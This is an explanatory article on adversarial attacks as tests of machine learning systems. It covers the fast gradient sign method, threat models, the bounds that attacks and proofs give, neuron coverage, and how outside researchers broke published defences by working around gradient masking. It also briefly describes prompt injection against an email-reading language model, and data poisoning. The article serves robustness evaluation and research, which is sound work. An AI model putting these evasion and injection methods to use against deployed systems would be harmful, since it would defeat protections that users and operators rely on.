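# Adversarial attacks as tests of machine learning systems, and why attacks have run ahead of defences

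## What attacks, tests and proofs are

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. A spammer who rewords a message until a filter lets it through is attacking such a system, and so is someone who slips false examples into the data it learns from. Researchers mount the same attacks on their own and one another's systems to find out how those systems behave when someone is trying to make them fail. This has become a common way to evaluate machine learning, alongside the older methods of measuring accuracy on ordinary examples and proving mathematically that a program has some property.

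The standard example of an adversarial attack uses a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the photograph to GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into the thousand categories of a collection called ImageNet. GoogLeNet labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then added calculated noise too faint for a person to notice, and GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the pictures.

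GoogLeNet is a model, a mathematical function that turns an input (here, pixel values) into an output (here, a degree of confidence in each category). The output depends on many adjustable numbers in the function, called parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the outputs match the labels people gave a set of example images. Developers then usually run a held-out test, which measures accuracy on ordinary examples kept out of training.

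The added noise is called the perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues let it change each pixel value by at most 0.007 on the scale GoogLeNet uses, which is about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. Every element of the perturbation η must lie between −ε and ε, where ε is the limit. Other researchers limit the perturbation's overall length instead, or the number of pixels it changes.

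The limit is part of a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. In the panda example, the attacker wants any wrong label, knows every parameter of the network, and may shift each pixel by up to ε. Knowing the internals is called white-box access. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. A model may withstand attacks under one threat model and fail under another, so an attack result means little unless the threat model is stated. In December 2016, Papernot and Goodfellow pointed out in *Breaking things is easy* that most machine learning until then had assumed no opponent.

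Researchers keep ε small so that they know the right answer for each of thousands of altered images without looking at them, since a slightly altered panda is still a panda. The limit does not mean that real attackers must be subtle. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, calls testing with small changes a toy game, useful for basic research but irrelevant to most practical security. He prefers to define an adversarial example broadly, as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err, whether or not the change is small. His example is a phone picture of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". An input counts even if it fails to fool the model, which is why researchers can speak of an error rate on adversarial examples.

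Finding the panda's perturbation takes the same calculus that trained the network. Training relies on a cost, J(θ, x, y), which grows as the output for image x moves away from the correct label y, with θ standing for the parameters. The gradient of the cost gives, for each parameter, the direction in which a nudge would raise it, and the training algorithm nudges the other way. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and takes the gradient with respect to the pixels. Each pixel then moves the full permitted distance in the direction that raises the cost:

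η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Goodfellow and colleagues named this single step the fast gradient sign method. It is designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest possible change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes a refinement that takes many smaller steps, clips the result to the same limit, and finds better adversarial examples.

Such slight changes are enough because there are so many of them. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the perturbation shifts the total by εmn. For an image of 100,000 pixel values and an ε of 0.007, the shift is 700m, although no single value has changed visibly. Random noise of the same size has no such effect on average, because its positive and negative contributions tend to cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks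 have the same weakness because engineers design them to behave in fairly linear ways so that they train easily.

### The first findings

People had fooled learned classifiers long before the panda example. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few carefully chosen changes to the wording of spam could get it past linear filters while leaving it readable. In 2013 two teams independently used gradients to find inputs that fool classifiers automatically, against neural networks as well as simpler models.

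*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) describes an attack on detectors that identify malicious PDF files by counting keywords in a file's structure. Removing part of a PDF tends to corrupt it, so the threat model let the attacker only add keywords, up to a fixed number. The attack lowered the detector's score for a malicious file as far as it could within that limit. A linear detector missed almost every malicious file after as few as 5 to 10 additions. An attacker who couldn't see the detector's parameters did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files, labelled with the real detector's outputs, and attacking the substitute.

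The neural networks in the same experiment at first looked much harder to evade. Their score was almost flat far from the boundary between "malicious" and "legitimate", so the attack had no slope to follow and stopped. When Biggio and colleagues added a term to the attack that drew the altered files towards known legitimate ones, evasion succeeded considerably more often. The networks had looked strong partly because the first attack was weak. This problem is related to what researchers now call gradient masking, in which a defence hides the slope that attacks follow without removing the model's errors.

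Biggio and colleagues proposed their attack as a way to evaluate classifiers. They argued that ordinary performance measures assume the data stay the same, which is false when an opponent alters the data. A designer should therefore plot how quickly the detection rate falls as the attacker's budget grows, and compare classifiers on that curve.

The other team, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), worked on deep networks for images and introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest perturbation that would produce it while keeping every pixel value within the valid range. In one test, they altered a varied set of correctly labelled photographs so that AlexNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled them "ostrich". For every network they studied and every sample they tried, they found a nearly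 identical image that the network misclassified.

Their comparison with random noise matters more for testing. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, perturbations with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left about half of them correctly classified. A tester who sampled at random around each image would therefore have been very unlikely to find the failures. Szegedy and colleagues also tested the examples they had made for one digit classifier on others, and between 2% and 87% of them caused errors, depending on the pair. The weakness was therefore not specific to a single training run, although some pairs of models shared little of it. Theorists are still working on its causes. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reports the result stated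 in its title.

### Testing and verification

Engineers outside machine learning have long distinguished testing a system from verifying it, and in June 2017 Goodfellow and Papernot applied the distinction to learned models in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*. Testing means running the system in a number of cases and watching for defects. Verification means arguing that the system will not misbehave across a whole range of cases. In its strict form, the argument is a proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set. Goodfellow and Papernot also asked whether testing or verification should cover only naturally occurring inputs or also those an opponent might construct. Either method can be used with either set of inputs, which gives four combinations.

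| | Natural inputs | Hostile inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Measure accuracy on a held-out test set | Attack each image in the test set, then measure accuracy on the altered images |
| Verify | Use statistical learning theory to bound the likely error rate on new examples of the same kind | Use a program such as Reluplex to prove that no permitted change to a given image alters its label |

A classifier that is accurate on ordinary inputs can fail on inputs altered by an attacker. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits. It misclassified 99% after a fast gradient sign attack with an ε of 0.25, on pixel values between 0 and 1. People can still read the altered digits easily.

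Held-out accuracy misses this because it is an average. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) observe in *SoK* that a model can score very well while getting large numbers of inputs wrong, if those inputs occur so rarely that they hardly affect the average. An attacker can search for these inputs and, as Goodfellow noted in 2018, send the same one repeatedly, so an otherwise rare mistake may happen every time the attacker uses the system.

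Statistical learning theory does not close the gap, because its guarantees concern the same average and assume that future inputs come from the same source as the training data. They are also often so loose that engineers ignore them. Goodfellow and Papernot concluded that security requires verification on hostile inputs. They wrote, "We should verify, but so far we only know how to test." Reluplex and the other verifiers of the time could show only that a label stays constant within a small neighbourhood of a given image, and nobody can list in advance all the images around which it should stay constant.

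The table also covers only attacks on the finished model's inputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers attacks at every stage of a system's life. In data poisoning, attackers alter or insert training data so that the trained model behaves as they wish. They can also interfere with training by changing its source code or, where many parties train one model jointly, by submitting corrupted updates. Once the model is deployed, they can use its inputs to make it err or to extract private facts about its training data. They can also work through the surrounding software. For example, a language model inside an email program reads messages from strangers, and a stranger can plant instructions there to divert it from its user's task, which is called prompt injection. A proof about pixel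 changes in a deployed classifier does not cover most of these attacks.

### What "a substitute for testing" could mean

Whether attacks can replace testing depends on what "testing" means. It could mean held-out tests, the wider range of checks that software engineers run, or proof, and the answer may differ for each.

Evaluators usually report the results of attacks on held-out test data as two figures, which *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) defines in the usual way. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct classifications that the attack overturns. Robust accuracy is the share of the full test set that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Strictly, it should count only inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows, including changes that no attack has found. If a model classifies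 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack overturns 450 of those classifications, the attack success rate is 50% and the measured robust accuracy is 45%. A useless model that labels every image "panda" has an attack success rate of zero, because no attack can change its label.

Robust accuracy does penalise that model, but it isn't enough to decide which of two sensible models to deploy. Goodfellow compared an undefended ImageNet classifier with a defended one that was less accurate on clean images. The defended model was the better choice only if attackers supplied at least about 7.1% of the inputs. Calculating that threshold requires both the clean accuracy and the accuracy under attack. He added that the accuracy under attack was uncertain, because a better attack could lower it.

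Software testing checks more than either figure measures. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, notes that the bug in a learned system may be in the data, the learning program or the framework that runs the program. A successful attack on the finished model shows that something is wrong but may not show which of these is at fault. Testers also need an oracle, a way of knowing the correct output, and for learned systems they often have none. One remedy is metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between outputs instead of a single right answer. Small-perturbation attacks fit that description rather well, because they check whether the label stays the same when the image barely changes. *EAST* (2026), which covers robots and other embodied systems, reviews further techniques, such as measuring how many of a network's neurons a set of tests activates, or automatically mutating inputs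 to find failures. Many of these techniques test one learned component, while others run the whole robot.

Searching for the worst case can improve software testing even when no one is attacking the system. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes agents that navigated three-dimensional mazes as well as people on average. Random sampling almost never found a maze on which the agents were likely to fail, but an adversarial search found such mazes, some of them surprisingly simple. Across the paper's experiments, adversarial searches took minutes to find failures that random testing would have taken days to find or missed altogether.

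A successful attack is a counterexample, and one is enough to refute a claim of robustness. A failed attack does not prove the claim, because attacks give only a lower bound on the number of failures, and a security guarantee needs an upper bound. Verification can supply a certificate, a proved bound within which no change to a given input alters the model's prediction, but it takes much more computation, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). Vassilev and colleagues report that even in avionics and cryptography, where formal proof has a long history, engineers use it mainly where regulations require it. In March 2025 they judged that the methods needed more research before they could handle the large models then in use.

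## What an attack can and cannot show about a system

A claim that a model is secure covers every input the threat model allows. Attacks can refute such a claim but cannot establish it, for reasons that fit into three premises:

1. A successful attack produces an allowed input on which the model errs, so it proves that a failure exists.
2. A failed attack shows only that one particular search found no such input.
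3. The security claim concerns all allowed inputs, including those the search never tried.

An attack therefore gives only a lower bound on the number of failing inputs. If it finds 300, there may be many more. Edsger Dijkstra, a pioneer of computer science, said of ordinary programs that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs", and Goodfellow and Papernot quote him to make the same point about machine learning. People still commonly infer from an unsuccessful attack that no input will make the system fail. In *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026) call this inference a failure of common logic.

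The argument can also be put in symbols. Let m(x′) be the amount by which the model's score for the best wrong label exceeds its score for the right one, so that the model errs whenever m(x′) is above zero. Let V be the largest value of m over all allowed inputs x′. An attack tries particular inputs, and the largest m it finds cannot exceed V. A sound verifier computes a number C that cannot be lower than V:

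largest m found by the attack ≤ V ≤ C

If the left-hand number is above zero, the model fails. If C is zero or less, the model is safe on every allowed input. Otherwise, the two numbers don't determine whether the model is safe.

A search amounts to a proof when it can try every case. *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning*, by Pei, Wang and colleagues, describes VeriVis, a tool that checks whether a classifier keeps the same label for an image under every rotation within five degrees. There are infinitely many angles, but pixel values and coordinates are whole numbers, so the rotations produce only finitely many different images and the tool can test them all. Changing each pixel independently produces far too many images to test. For a 28-by-28 image of a digit in which each pixel's value may change by one step, Pei and colleagues put the number of candidates at up to 2⁷⁸⁴, or about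 10²³⁶.

A successful attack refutes a claim only if it stays within the threat model stated with that claim. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a defence meant to withstand perturbations of overall length up to 1.5. Fooling the model with a different kind of change reveals something useful, perhaps that the defence has little practical value, but does not break the defence. Defenders must therefore state a threat model, because without one either no experiment can contradict their claims or almost any experiment can.

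### Bracketing the robust accuracy

Attacks give an upper bound on robustness and proofs give a lower bound, so a tester who uses both can find a range that contains the true figure. Suppose a classifier labels 940 of 1,000 test images correctly. Under attack, 640 of them stay correct, and a verifier proves that 450 of those are safe. The true number of safe images is then between 450 and 640.

| What the tester knows about the image | Images |
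|---|---|
| The model gets it wrong without any attack | 60 |
| The model gets it right, but the attack overturns the label | 300 |
| The label survives the attack, but the tester has no proof | 190 |
| The tester has a proof that no allowed change alters the correct label | 450 |

Robust accuracy on these images is between 45% and 64%. Anyone who reports 64% is assuming that all 190 undecided images are safe.

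A better attack can lower the upper figure, and a better verifier can raise the lower one. Some of the 190 images may have adversarial examples that the attack missed. Others may be safe but remain unverified, because the verifiers that run on larger networks save time by computing a conservative C, which can be above zero even when V is not. Some verifiers always settle the question, but Gokavarapu and colleagues note that the running time of these verifiers can grow exponentially with network size.

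Testers can narrow the range by combining attacks image by image, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. Suppose a second attack also leaves 640 of the 1,000 images correctly classified, but causes errors on 40 that the system classified correctly under the first. Each attack alone gives 64%, but the system classifies only 600 images correctly under both, so the upper figure drops to 60%.

The bracket applies only to these 1,000 images, because the proofs cover no others. If they are a random sample of the images the model will receive, sampling error adds about three percentage points either side of the 64%. Auditors of privacy-preserving training algorithms similarly compare what an attack can extract with a proved limit on leakage.

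### Random trials and directed search

Random testing can put an upper bound on a system's failure rate, which an attack cannot do. Suppose a system fails on a share p of the inputs it receives. The chance that n independent random trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3. A tester who sees no failure in n trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, or 0.03% for 10,000 trials.

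This statistical bound holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. An attacker chooses inputs, so a failure rate of 0.03%, or even one in a billion, may offer no protection. Random trials are also very poor at finding rare failures. If one input in a billion fails, 10,000 random trials have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a failure. Carlini and colleagues calculate that the chance for a million trials is just under 0.1%. A directed search may find the same failure quickly, because it uses information about where the model is weak.

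With random trials, a tester can calculate the chance of missing a failure that occurs at a given frequency. A directed search usually makes that chance much smaller, but nobody knows what it is. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a powerful adversary tries to make a system misbehave and fails, this is strong evidence that unforeseen randomness won't make it misbehave either. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on how powerful the adversary is, since a weak attack can also find nothing in a fragile model.

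For systems where a single failure would be catastrophic, random testing may require more trials than anyone can run. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a company that judges one at-fault crash to outweigh 100 million miles of faultless driving. To be reasonably confident that its car crashes less often than that, the company would have to drive at least 100 million miles. For 95% confidence, it would need 300 million miles by the 3/n rule.

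### Using attacks to find rare failures

Uesato and colleagues measured how much a directed search helps in this situation. They tested two kinds of agent, programs that had learned by trial and error to act in a simulated world. One drove a racing car and failed if it hit a wall, and the other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell over. The search could choose only the starting condition of each trial, which was a track shape for the car or a standing pose for the humanoid. It chose from the same pool as random testing, so the failures it found could also happen in ordinary use, without an attacker.

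A well-trained agent fails so rarely that there are almost no failures to learn from. A typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. The researchers therefore used records from training, when earlier and weaker versions of the agent had failed more often, to train a second network that predicts the chance of failure from the starting condition. They then drew 1,000 random tracks (or 10,000 random poses), ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed.

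| Median agent | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, directed search | 5 | 33 |
| Time to find a failure, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time to find a failure, directed search | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |

The search needed fewer episodes than random testing, with a median reduction of 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. Including the time needed to train the predictor, it was 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid. By the 3/n rule, random testing would need about 330,000 episodes, more than the agent's whole training, to have a 95% chance of seeing the humanoid fall even once. An evaluator who stopped at 30,000 would see no falls about three times in four.

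Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler method: rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. This often found failures with far less effort than random testing. For one humanoid agent, though, it found no failures, because an agent can learn to handle the cases it has already met while still failing on others. A fixed list of old failures generally has this weakness.

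Their other result goes beyond a lower bound. A search that concentrates on hard cases will see the agent fail far more often than it would in ordinary use, but the tester can correct for this by weighting. Let p(x) be the probability density of starting condition x in ordinary use and q(x) its density in the search, and let c be 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it does not. The estimated failure rate over n episodes is

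P̂ = (1/n) Σ c · p(x)/q(x)

On average this weighted estimate equals the true rate, provided that the search has some chance of choosing every starting condition that can lead to a failure. Getting within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time took 750 episodes for the driving agent, compared with 11,000 under random testing, and 15,000 for the humanoid, compared with 510,000. The researchers then used the method to choose among 50 versions of a humanoid agent saved at different points in training. In random testing, 36 of them never failed, so they could not be ranked against each other. The version chosen using the weighted estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using random testing. Taking the latest version would have been a poor strategy, because reliability rose and fell during training.

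The estimate is still not a guarantee. If the final agent fails in ways that weaker versions never did, the predictor will steer the search away from those failures and the estimated rate will usually be too low. The method also estimates the rate for only one distribution of starting conditions, in a simulator where failures are easy to recognise. Within those limits, the experiment shows that attack methods can be much better than random trials at estimating how often a system fails.

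### What attacks miss

Attacks cannot replace ordinary held-out tests or the wider checks that software engineers run, because they don't cover everything that either of these covers.

A system's average performance is the most obvious thing an attack cannot show, and Goodfellow needed it to calculate his 7.1% threshold. Carlini and colleagues add that some defences refuse to classify inputs that look suspicious, so the evaluator must also measure how often these defences reject harmless inputs.

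Attacks within a small pixel limit also show little about how a system handles natural changes such as fog, blur or a tilted camera. Pei and colleagues complain that standard attacks are designed to find the easiest errors with minimal noise, rather than as many errors as possible. Carlini and colleagues advise anyone who claims general robustness for an image classifier to test rotations, shifts, common corruptions and random noise as well. They think a model that small perturbations can fool will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models. A model that resists small perturbations may still fail under those threat models.

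Gokavarapu and colleagues give a bound for natural shifts that makes clear how much of the work an ordinary test has to do:

loss after the shift ≤ loss before the shift + ρL

Here ρ limits how far the inputs have moved on average, and L limits how fast the model's loss can change as an input moves. If the average loss before the shift is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and L is 2, the average loss after the shift is at most 0.25. An ordinary test on held-out data estimates the loss before the shift. An upper limit on L has to be proved, because an attack that finds a steep change shows only that L is at least that large. The bound also assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same after the shift, which testing on the old data cannot confirm.

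Mistakes in the specification are harder to catch. Kohli and colleagues define a bug as any behaviour that is inconsistent with the specification, meaning what the designers intended the system to do. An attack, however, looks for breaches of the rule the tester wrote down. Suppose the rule is that turning an image never changes its class. That is true of a photograph of a dog, but a handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9. A digit classifier that obeyed the rule would misclassify the turned digit, and neither an attack nor a proof based on the rule would reveal the error. The usual rule, that a small perturbation should not change the label, has a milder version of this problem. Goodfellow and Papernot call the neighbourhoods in use somewhat arbitrary, and presume that the true region in which a label should stay constant is larger and less regular.

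Finally, attacks find the failures that attackers want. Someone attacking a malware detector wants it to accept a malicious file, not to block a harmless one. The second error matters more to an office whose payroll program is quarantined. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022) also describes errors that spread when several models in one system affect each other's training, which an attack on a single finished model may never reveal.

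### Knowing which output is correct

An attack counts as successful only if someone can tell that the output is wrong. When the perturbation is small, the original label still applies, but larger changes to the image require another rule. In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, the rule was whether the simulated car hit the wall. Pei and colleagues argue that a complete specification for driving on real roads is impractical because it would amount to recreating the logic of a human driver. They instead use partial rules about which changes should not affect the output.

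Partial rules require the tester to use judgement. DeepTest adds rain or fog to road scenes and checks the steering angle that a driving network outputs. Many slightly different angles are safe, so the tool accepts an angle if its squared distance from the human driver's angle is at most λ times the network's average squared error on the original scenes. If λ is too small, the tool reports harmless variation as error, and if it is too large, the tool misses real errors. The number of failures found therefore depends partly on the tester's choice of λ. False alarms inflate this number, so the lower bound from an attack is only as reliable as the rule used to identify failures.

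Another approach is to run several systems built for the same task and treat any disagreement as a sign of error. This needs no labels, but each test requires several runs. It also misses mistakes that all the systems make, and Marijan and Gotlieb note that even separately built systems can share mistakes.

### Neuron coverage

Even with a reliable rule for spotting errors, a tester who has found no failure still has to decide when to stop looking. Software engineers partly answer this with coverage measures, such as the share of a program's statements that the tests have executed. Statement coverage is useless for a neural network, because any single input runs all the code. *DeepXplore* (2017), the paper on an earlier tool by Pei and colleagues, proposed counting neurons, the network's small computing units, instead:

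neuron coverage = (neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold t) / (all neurons)

As Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) explain in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, the hope is that higher coverage means the tests have exercised more of the network's behaviour and left fewer bugs undetected. Ordinary tests seemed to leave much unexercised, since a standard set of 10,000 test digits covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three digit classifiers. DeepXplore therefore altered inputs to activate inactive neurons, using realistic changes such as brightening the whole image. The measure spread, and *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) reports that it appears in the 2020 guidelines on testing AI systems from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC.

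Later evidence has mostly gone against coverage measures. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) reports that adversarial examples are scattered throughout the space that these measures divide up, while natural examples are very sparse. It argues that the bugs credited to high coverage more likely came from the adversarial search that the tools ran at the same time. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Dong, Liu and colleagues trained 25 image classifiers, attacked each in three ways and retrained it separately on the results of each attack, for a total of 100 models including the originals. Across those models, coverage had little correlation with robustness, and raising it did not help make a model more robust.

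The most direct test of neuron coverage is in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* by Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020). They modified two standard attacks by adding a term that increased neuron coverage, and used them to generate 2,095 test suites for eight networks. If coverage helps, suites with higher coverage should contain more successful attacks. Only 2 of the 64 correlations between coverage and attack success were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images. They do not call the measure useless, but they warn against making it the goal of test generation.

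Coverage-driven testing is worth using alongside attacks, because the two evidently find different failures. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication study, confirms that coverage-driven methods are less effective than gradient attacks. But it also finds that retraining a model on gradient attacks does not repair the defects that the coverage-driven methods uncover.

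Newer measures do not always behave as a measure of coverage should. One leading measure, NLC, measures how widely neuron outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that it can fall when a tester adds tests. If two inputs give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger suite includes every test in the smaller one. NLC's designers chose to ignore any test that lowers the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests, by up to 10.42% in Kim and colleagues' experiments. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to decide when to stop.

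A better formula might fix those faults, but it would not remove a doubt raised in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024). High coverage means the tests have exercised the features the network learned in training, so a test set with the same biases as the training set will score well while missing whatever the network never learned.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, found that coverage in language models also reflects the variety of test inputs more than the errors they cause. In most of the 33 configurations they tried, coverage tracked how diverse a set of test inputs was. But inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with random noise added, so nearly all of the gain came from the inputs being new. A tester can reasonably use coverage to check that a test suite is varied, but it gives almost no indication of how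 many failures remain.

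## When an attack is strong enough to serve as a test

How much a tester learns from a failed attack depends on how strong the attack was. The best evidence comes from image classifiers, where outside researchers have repeatedly attacked defences that had passed their designers' own tests, and most of those defences failed. The designers' attacks had often failed for reasons unrelated to how many errors the model made.

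### Gradient masking

Goodfellow and Papernot's *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* uses a thought experiment to explain gradient masking, in which a defence hides the model's gradient but doesn't fix its errors.

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of an aeroplane "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". A tiny change to the image shifts those percentages slightly, so an attacker can work out which changes make "cat" more likely and keep making them. Now suppose the owner switches the classifier to output only the top label. A tiny change now leaves the output at "airplane", so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. A tester who relied on this attack would record the image as safe. But the classifier still gives every image the same label as before, so every adversarial example that worked before the switch still works.

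An attacker can find those examples with a substitute model, as Biggio and colleagues did for their PDF detector. The attacker trains the substitute to give the same labels as the classifier. The substitute outputs probabilities, so it has a gradient, and the attacker follows that gradient to make adversarial examples. The original classifier very often misclassifies these examples too.

Real defences hide the gradient less obviously, and sometimes by accident. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show that large scores alone can hide it. A classifier computes a score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. With cross-entropy, the usual cost function, the gradient shrinks towards zero as the probability of the correct label approaches 1. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves the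 classifier's decisions unchanged, but pushes that probability so close to 1 that the computer may round the gradient to zero.

Croce and Hein found a published defence whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel. The classifier was 81.30% accurate on clean images. An attack using the usual loss reduced its accuracy only to 79.67%, but one using a loss unaffected by the scale of the classifier's scores reduced it to 41.16%.

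### What happened when outsiders retested defences

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods that detect adversarial examples so that a system can reject them instead of trying to classify them correctly. The methods came from the first seven papers to propose such detectors.

Carlini and Wagner first tested the ten detectors against an attacker who did not know a detector was there. Even against this attacker, six did much worse than their designers had believed, because the attack was stronger than the ones the designers had used. One detector caught 99% of the adversarial examples from simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also rejected 28% of harmless images.

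They then told the attacker about each detector, so that the attacker could try to fool both the detector and the classifier. These attacks defeated all ten detectors. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. One of the ten had caught 98.5% of the examples from an attacker who ignored it, but an attacker who took it into account succeeded every time, with perturbations only about 10% larger.

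One detector worked on a standard set of handwritten digits because of a quirk in the data. The images have black borders, which typical attacks happened to brighten slightly, and the detector responded to that change. It found no difference between natural and adversarial images when they were colour photographs.

A year later Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, retested every defence accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that came with a claim of white-box robustness but no proof. Seven of the nine masked the gradient, and new attacks broke six of those completely and the other partially.

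Some of the seven defences cleaned up each image before classifying it, using a step with no usable gradient. Since the step barely changed the image, Athalye and colleagues calculated the gradient as though the step did nothing, which was accurate enough for the attack to work. Others altered the image or the network at random on each run, so the gradient from a single run was misleading. Averaging the gradient over many runs solved that problem, although the designers of one such defence had dismissed an attack of this kind as "computationally impossible".

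Designers had tried an adaptive attack on almost no defences in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues still got round all thirteen defences they examined. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. A common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence without fitting it to the new one.

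| Defence | Retested by | Accuracy the designers reported under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (a coarser code for pixel values) with adversarial training | Athalye and colleagues | 80% | 30% |
| Image clean-up steps | Athalye and colleagues | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Athalye and colleagues | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moves each image towards more typical ones) | Athalye and colleagues | 46% | 9% |
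| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | Tramèr and colleagues | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes (many networks vote) | Tramèr and colleagues | 57% | Under 5% |

The rows use different datasets and networks, so the figures are comparable only within a row. Tramèr and colleagues reported on all thirteen defences they chose, but they chose them to illustrate different ideas, so the thirteen failures do not show that every defence of the period would have failed. The seven out of nine from ICLR 2018 is a better estimate of how often published claims were wrong, because it covers a whole conference.

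Defences have continued to fail. *Cutting through Buggy Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Carlini (2024), reports that fixing one line of code was enough to break Sabre, a defence published that year at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a major security conference. *AutoAdvExBench*, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), reports that by March 2025 later analyses had found more than thirty peer-reviewed defences ineffective.

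### Adversarial training

The two defences from ICLR 2018 that did not mask the gradient were both forms of adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average cost J on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average cost after an attacker has done the worst that the limit ε allows:

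min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every element of δ between −ε and ε

The inner maximum is an attack, and the outer minimum is training. In practice, the algorithm attacks a batch of images using the current model, adjusts the parameters so that the model classifies the altered images better, and then repeats both steps on the next batch.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the result depends on the attack used in training. Early versions used the single-step fast gradient sign method. Goodfellow and Papernot report that the resulting models usually resisted new examples from that attack but failed against slower, multi-step attacks. The training had flattened the gradient more than it had corrected the errors.

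Aleksander Madry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), a stronger attack that takes many small steps within the limit. They reported 47.04% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an ε of about 0.031 on pixel values from 0 to 1. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% in 2018 and could not refute the claim. Two years later Croce and Hein lowered the figure to 44.04%, a small drop compared with those in the table.

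Adversarial training lasted better partly because it targets the model's errors directly and leaves the gradient usable, so the designers' own attacks could find most of the failures that later attacks would. The claim was also modest, since the model still failed on more than half of the images. The other ICLR defence that survived had a claimed accuracy of only 16%, at about half the perturbation limit, and that claim held up because its designers had tested it with a strong attack. A defence can survive a retest and still be weak, because the retest only checks whether the claim was accurate.

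Adding a second defence to adversarial training can make it worse. When combined with adversarial training, thermometer encoding had 30% accuracy under attack and k-winners-take-all had 0.16%, both well below adversarial training alone. The added component weakened the attack used in training, so the model never learned to resist a strong one.

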